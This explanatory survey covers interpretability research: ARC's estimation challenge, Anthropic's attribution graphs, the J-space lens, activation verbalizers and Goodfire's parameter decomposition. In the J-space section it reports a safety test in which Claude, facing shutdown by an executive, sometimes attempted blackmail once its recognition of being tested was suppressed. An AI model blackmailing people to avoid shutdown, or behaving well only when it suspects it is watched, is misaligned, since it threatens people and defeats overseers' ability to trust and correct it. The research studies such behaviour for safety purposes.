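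With 432 weights, checking cases is no longer practical, so the researchers looked for neurons they could interpret, as in the work on curve detectors and modular addition. They found a pair of neurons that receive almost nothing from the other 14. Calling them m and d, their weights are close to these:

new m = ReLU(m + d)

new d = ReLU(x − m − d)

For a list that begins 2, 5, 3, they behave as follows:

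| After reading | m | d | m + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The neuron m holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest one. The neuron d holds the amount by which the latest number beats that record, or 0 if it does not. Together they keep a running maximum. (If all the numbers so far are negative, the maximum stays at 0.)

Three more neurons build on this pair. The first computes the running maximum minus the latest number. The second does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and the third leaves out the number before that. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number in the list. The Center extended the idea by building a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99 per cent of the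 time.

This account of five neurons is readable and derived from the weights, but it did not lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

The other 11 neurons mostly have dense connections, so the researchers could not isolate them in the same way. The hand-built network does not explain them either. It has 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, and the Center could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. The trained network may not do the task the same way. Treating the hand-built network as an explanation would also lead us to expect 99 per cent accuracy, but the trained network's accuracy is just over 95 per cent.

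The analysis also treats the weights in the two formulas above as exactly 1, −1 and 0, although they are only close to those values. The resulting error is small for m and d but more significant for neurons that build on other neurons. In the ten-weight network, a mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 accounted for all the mistakes. An estimate for the larger network has to include many such mismatches and how they combine.

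### The open challenge and ARC's wider programme

The Center challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Because one estimate could be right by luck, the Center suggested testing a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

Nobody appears to have succeeded. Some people who took up the challenge soon described more of the network's structure, partly by fitting formulas to its activations, but a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the weights. In May 2026, the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that good estimates for trained networks were challenging "even for tiny models". At the end of August, Hilton (2026), one of the Center's leaders, gave a talk about these networks, *Miniature mathematical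 mysteries*, and still described matching sampling as a target that "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

The Center has made more progress with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a network of fully connected layers without running it on any input. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to work out how each layer changes the average and variance of the activations and the correlations between neurons. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 0.40. More accurate versions also track how the activations depart from a bell curve.

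For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30 per cent, although that many samples would usually include no such event.

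These networks have learned nothing, so they contain no running maxima or other features to read. A good mechanistic estimate therefore does not require readable parts. Having five readable neurons also did not produce a good estimate. The Center accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

This work is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to *Competing with sampling*, the conjecture is that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing, provided the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the particular weights. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to be understandable to humans. The Center requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions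 about the network, so that it can't simply contain the answer.

The conjecture is based on the idea that a result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs when a rough analysis predicts 50. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can check the combinations.

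The Center had also hoped for a stronger result, that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by a certain margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that this is false in general, after an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The original principle, which requires only that the estimator match sampling, is still open.

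The practical aim is to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ sampled runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

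The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes the full plan, which is to watch a model's training, record structure as it forms in the weights, use that structure to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. The plan depends on watching training because finished weights could in principle have structure that no practical analysis can find. The author concedes that the part about finding and using structure consists largely of half-formed ideas, and that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this.

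### Full understanding or useful understanding

Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for them in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but a programmer can still draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which shows the program's state directly and exposes assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. He also expects full understanding to stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it will stop working on a new kind of system.

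Gao adds that progress is measurable, because every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but we would expect the same scores if the goal were out of reach, which Gao grants is possible.

A commenter on Gao's post argued that to answer a question about a network with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer, and that no one can hold that much detail in mind. Arguments that fall short of certainty run into practical problems, such as networks that compensate when a researcher removes a component. The commenter also asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for partial answers. The Center's programme avoids the first objection by giving the explanation to an algorithm instead of a person. That may make a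 network's behaviour predictable, but it does not provide the debugger Gao wants.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and went on to run Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to understand models fully. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that this vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He does not expect researchers ever to understand a model so thoroughly that the unexplained part is too small to contain deception. He also doubts that any other method could guarantee that a model is not deceptive.

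Nanda defends partial understanding by citing what it has achieved. In one exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a language model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team that could use an interpretability tool on the model's activations won. Nanda also cites probes, which can detect that a request is harmful even when its wording gets the model to help. They take little enough computation to run every time someone uses a model. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

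Two of the best-known teams in the field have moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that the Google DeepMind team had turned to problems where it could be more directly useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent.

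Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that useful methods may fail when they matter most. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks most people in the field should keep working on those methods while some prepare an alternative. Nanda, who doesn't want the field to shrink, could accept much of this argument for a division of labour, but he and Christiano disagree about the odds. The 432-weight network somewhat supports Nanda's pessimism, since researchers have put substantial effort into it and it is billions of times smaller than the largest language models.

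Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that a short mechanistic explanation may not exist. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might have to fit into a paragraph. If so much compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could have been far smaller. Compression also tends to lose the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study AI from the top down, through patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules.

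The ten-weight network illustrates their point about unusual cases. "It compares the two numbers" is a good short description, but it doesn't account for any of the network's mistakes, which all involve nearly equal numbers. The Center's estimate does account for them, because it tracks the mismatch between a₀ and a₁.

Their point about length applies to explanations for people. The Center allows an explanation to be as long as the network, so a length of terabytes does not disqualify it. Length is also not the only obstacle, because the 432 weights still lack an adequate explanation even though they would fit into less than two kilobytes at four bytes per weight.

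Christiano answers the argument from complexity by separating two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, however long. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained the surprising patterns they found. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, so if gradient descent can produce a network's behaviour, a similar search could produce the explanation. He puts the probability of the second claim below one half, and the probability that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

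## Tracing the intermediate steps inside Claude

Researchers cannot yet completely explain even 432 weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is far too large for a complete explanation. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that aim, more modestly, to describe some of the steps the model takes in responding to a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

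A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. The layers of neurons, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one token's list at a time. Anthropic's method keeps the attention heads and replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret.

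### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, as expected under superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this overlap. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and the weights leading out of it give the feature's direction.

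Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations badly and for using too many features. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations in two ways:

(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

Both versions are exact, but the penalty used in training the autoencoder favours the one with a single feature. The two activations alone would not determine which version to choose. Researchers then label each feature, mostly by reading the passages of text that activate it.

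A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same sparse design, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For layer 3, for example:

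features at layer 3 = JumpReLU(E₃ × residual stream at layer 3)

predicted MLP output at layer 3 = D₁ × features at layer 1 + D₂ × features at layer 2 + D₃ × features at layer 3

E₃ and the three Ds are grids of trained weights, and JumpReLU sets a number to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold.

Letting features skip layers makes the results shorter and easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found that transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at the first layer. But the original model may contain a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which the merged version hides.

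The largest transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Anthropic's best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model had the same top prediction for the next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. The predictions differ partly because errors at each layer feed into the next.

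To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They run the original model, measure how far each of the transcoder's predictions is from the real MLP output, and add the difference to the replacement as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

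With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to feature t, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.5, then t receives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Feature t becomes active if this sum exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs.

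Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the features that have little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The diagram often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting diagrams as subjective simplifications.

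### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains both routes. In the longer one, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then together promote "Austin". In the shorter one, Dallas features connect directly to "Austin".

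The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in Claude itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, and they also swapped one group for another.

| Change to Claude's activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and Claude names another state's capital |
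| Suppress features for "capital" | Capital-naming features weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress capital-naming features | Claude's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace Texas features with California features | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping them in is the most convincing test, because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer. The effects on other features are weaker evidence. The technique holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the agreement with the graph before that layer is automatic. The researchers also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. But they chose their labels and groups before seeing the results.

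The experiments show that a representation of Texas is a real step on the way to the answer, but not how Claude's weights get from Dallas to Texas. This is because the graph makes that connection through transcoder features, which replace the MLP weights that an explanation would have to cover.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In another, the last digits 6 and 9 lead to a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

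The step that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Claude needs something like this table because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly. The feature's input is an amount that depends on one number plus an amount that depends on the other, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs both exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must as well. A feature that responds to every way of making 5 would therefore also respond to a way of making 4 or 6.

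Interventions mostly supported the account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit while keeping the answer's rough size the same. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The graph identified which digit would change but did not reliably predict its new value.

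The researchers then asked Claude how it had got its answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for this longer conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before, with no sign of the method Claude described. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to do arithmetic.

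The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of the journal appeared in 1995, and the feature is active because adding 36 to 1959 gives that year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed Claude's prediction from 1995 to 1998. This makes it more likely that the feature is a reusable part of Claude's arithmetic, since the evidence no longer depends on a single prompt.

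Arithmetic also allowed an unusually strict check on the labels. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so the researchers could chart every feature on all of them. They found many mistakes in labels they had chosen by reading sample texts. For instance, they had labeled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can chart a feature about refusing harmful requests on every possible input, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find.

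The same arithmetic can be described in other ways. Ameisen and colleagues note that Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started by studying how language models represent numbers, found evidence for a version of the clock algorithm. The rough-size and last-digit features could be another way of dividing up that computation, and Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that their description is the simplest.

### What the graphs leave out

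Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason, because they influence other parts of the graph but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one test, researchers wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

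Another reason is that the method takes the attention patterns as given. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, Claude correctly picked option B. The graph shows information about the letter B travelling from that option to the answer, but not how Claude recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happens through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

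The graphs also omit inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question it should have declined, researchers need to know what kept those features inactive.

Features can be too narrow as well. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, but their features were even narrower.

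Replacement models that imitated the original better were not more faithful to it either. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations of an original model and its corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew with each further layer, and grew slightly more with larger transcoders. The graphs are therefore more reliable about effects one layer later than about effects many layers later.

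Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode later replicated and extended the work in a report published on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

### What connects the graphs to the weights

An arrow in an attribution graph depends on a feature's activation and on the attention patterns, both of which change with the prompt. An explanation of the weights has to cover every prompt, but one graph can only show how some of those weights contributed to the model's response to one prompt.

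Most of the weights behind the arrows also belong to the transcoder, which learned to imitate the MLPs, rather than to Claude. The graph omits the MLPs' own weights but keeps some of Claude's others, including those that determine what an attention head passes on from a token it attends to. Parameter decomposition splits the original weights instead of replacing them, and some researchers argue that the original neurons are readable enough without a replacement.

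The transcoder's weights do allow a description that holds across prompts. Suppose a feature adds 2 and 1 to two entries in the residual stream, and a later feature multiplies those entries by 3 and −1. The direct connection between them is

2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5

whatever the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. The trouble is that millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost any two have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to unrelated concepts.

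They tried two remedies. One gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together in sample texts. This produced much more sensible lists, but it again relies heavily on activations, and it misses cases where one feature suppresses another, since those two are rarely active together.

The other remedy was to look only at features that matter for a narrow task. For addition, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This is the closest the two papers come to reading a general algorithm from weights, though it is the replacement model's algorithm.

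### J-space: the words an activation tends to produce

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 interpret activations without building a replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use what they call the Jacobian lens to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging the results over a thousand prompts gives a single grid of numbers, J, for each layer. Apart from some rescaling, the score for each word comes from

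word scores = U × J × activation

where U is the model's own set of weights for turning the final layer into a score for every token. The averaging picks out words that an activation tends to make the model say in general, even if it does not say them this time.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the spider and ant components of the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that require an unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

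Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the spider component already contains some of the answer 8, because if it did, both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all combinations of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it seems to matter a great deal for reasoning. In one test, they found the representation of an unstated step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the J-space part from changing in response.

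Much of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. When Claude was given a passage in Spanish and asked to name a famous author in that language, swapping Spanish for French in the J-space changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. Removing the strongest J-space contents brought performance on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests.

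The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, which, according to one theory, makes some information in the human brain available for speech and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities between the two. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

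The researchers also used the lens to study behaviour in safety tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly while the model was still reading. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The model had evidently behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most of the altered runs.

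This work, unlike the attribution graphs, examines some of Claude's own MLP weights. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify J-space directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads also passes J-space contents from token to token. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced the rate at which Claude could report a concept inserted into its activations from 54 to 9 per cent. However, these measurements don't show what calculation the weights perform with "spider" once it is in J-space.

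Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) appears as two words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers.

### Translating activations into sentences

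Other methods produce whole sentences. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. They inserted the activations into the prompt at placeholder tokens and added a question in English. The training tasks included answering yes-or-no questions and predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on questions whose answers were missing from the text the original model had read.

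If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether the oracle can put it into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models together. The activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is more accurate.

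Both models start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on summaries of the source texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5, because the verbalizer produces nonsense without this step. This initial training brings their reconstruction score to 0.3 or 0.4, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Further training brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

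The reward doesn't require a description to be true, so the researchers checked some descriptions by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the next line began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6, and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

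The descriptions also contain confabulations, or invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's internal state are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong about the underlying computation, but nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

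Even an unreliable description can be a useful lead. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language, and that it represented the language well before writing a word of it. This lead helped the researchers find the cause in the training data, where faulty examples paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

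## Splitting a small language model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's original weights into a sum of simple parts and works out which parts matter for each input. Anthropic's attribution graphs, by contrast, replace Claude's MLP weights with a transcoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to explain a language model through parameter decomposition. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, led the project.

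Goodfire starts with the weights because activations are only the results of a computation, which the weights carry out together with nonlinearities such as ReLU. It compares activations to a model's thoughts, and argues that reading the thoughts does not explain the computations behind them. A transcoder is also a wider network with a different design, so it may produce the right activations through steps that the original network could not take. By contrast, any combination of parts of the original weights is a set of weights that the original network could have had. Goodfire also has a practical motive, since it is hard to edit a model precisely using an explanation that does not refer to its weights.

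### From whole-network parts to rank-one parts

A set of numbers can be split into a sum in endless ways, so the method needs a standard for a good split. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread over several layers, but together they form one part. Removing that part should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then.

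Attribution-based parameter decomposition used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for an input. It kept a preset number of the highest-scoring parts and trained them to reproduce the network's output. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But each part took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess how many parts an input would require, and gradients often estimate a part's importance poorly.

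*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its version of the method splits each weight matrix (the grid of weights that turns one set of activations into another) into rank-one parts. Each part computes one weighted sum of its inputs and adds fixed multiples of that sum to the outputs.

Consider a matrix with four weights, which turns the inputs a and b into two outputs:

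first output = 2a + b

second output = a + 2b

One way to split it is as follows:

- Part 1 adds 1.5 × (a + b) to both outputs.
- Part 2 adds 0.5 × (a − b) to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

If a and b are both 1, both outputs are 3. Part 1 produces both outputs, because part 2 computes 1 − 1 = 0. If a is 1 and b is −1, the outputs are 1 and −1, and part 2 produces both. Another split would put everything that depends on a in one part and everything that depends on b in the other, but then each of these inputs would require both parts. Which split is better therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. The first is better if a and b are always equal or opposite in the data, and the second is better if one of them is always zero.

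The general formula is

weight matrix ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

where V is the direction that a part reads from the incoming activations and U is the direction it writes to the outgoing ones. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

The stochastic version was at first tested only on toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended it to a toy transformer and one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The stochastic version checks which parts are unneeded by removing them in random amounts. When the Goodfire team applied it to whole language models, they found that random removal missed serious faults. Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the most damaging removals.

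### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

For each token, a second network gives every part a score g, from 0 if the part is not needed to 1 if it is. This network is itself a transformer, with several times as many weights as the model under study. The researchers then multiply each part by a number m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

masked matrix = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + m₃U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with a score of 1 is always fully on, while a part with a score of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. Whatever the values of r, the model should give nearly the same output as with its original weights. Nobody can try every combination, so training uses both random values of r and values optimised to distort the output as much as possible.

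Training also penalises high scores, which keeps the number of needed parts small. A further penalty discourages a part from doing two unrelated jobs by penalising one part needed half the time slightly more than two parts together that are each needed a quarter of the time. Anything in the original matrix that the parts don't cover goes into a remainder, which always counts as unneeded.

An easier test would require only that the output stay the same when all the unneeded parts are removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show that passing this test would prove little. For each text in the training data, they invent a part that produces the right output for that text, and score it 1 there and 0 on every other text. They then add one last part, scored 0 everywhere, that makes the parts sum to the original weights. Each text now requires only one part, and every output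 is right. But these parts are a lookup table, which anyone could write without examining how the network works.

The same trick works on a network with a single weight of 2 and three training inputs, 1, 2 and 3. Each input gets its own part, equal to 2, and a last part of −4 brings the total to 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. For the input 1, its own part alone gives the correct output of 2. But switching on the part for the input 2 halfway raises both the weight and the output to 3. The strict test rejects this decomposition because a supposedly unneeded part changes the output.

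The strict test also means that explanations can be combined. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Otherwise, explanations of single prompts might not combine into an explanation of the model.

An adversarial test can be too strict, however. Under superposition, unused mechanisms still add small errors, which mostly cancel out. An unrestricted adversary could keep the errors that raise an output and remove those that lower it. The researchers therefore evaluate a decomposition with an adversary that must use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to rely on systematic faults. They do not know how robust a decomposition needs to be.

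### How well the parts reproduce the model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and the researchers trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of the weights. The decomposition allows up to 38,912 parts but uses about 10,000, and the average token requires 205 of these.

| Weights used | Loss |
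|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unneeded parts reduced by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. By that measure, the parts selected for each token miss much of what the model learned later, even though these differences look small.

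The adversarial test is harder to pass. Each result is a divergence, which is 0 if the altered model assigns the same probabilities as the original.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. A long enough search can therefore find supposedly unneeded parts whose removal makes the model worse than this uniform model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, but they think a decomposition could do substantially better than this.

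Many of the parts are easy to interpret. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to "it". To measure how interpretable the parts are, the researchers gave an AI judge several passages that activate a part and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The judge did about as well with these parts as with transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored scores below 0.1.

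The decomposition also increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods for the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on other objectives.

The methods differed more clearly when the researchers increased their capacity. Transcoders used nearly all of the extra features, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (counted slightly differently from above) even when its capacity grew eightfold. This is because, under the strict test, an artificially narrow part would disturb the output whenever the adversary switched it on in the wrong place.

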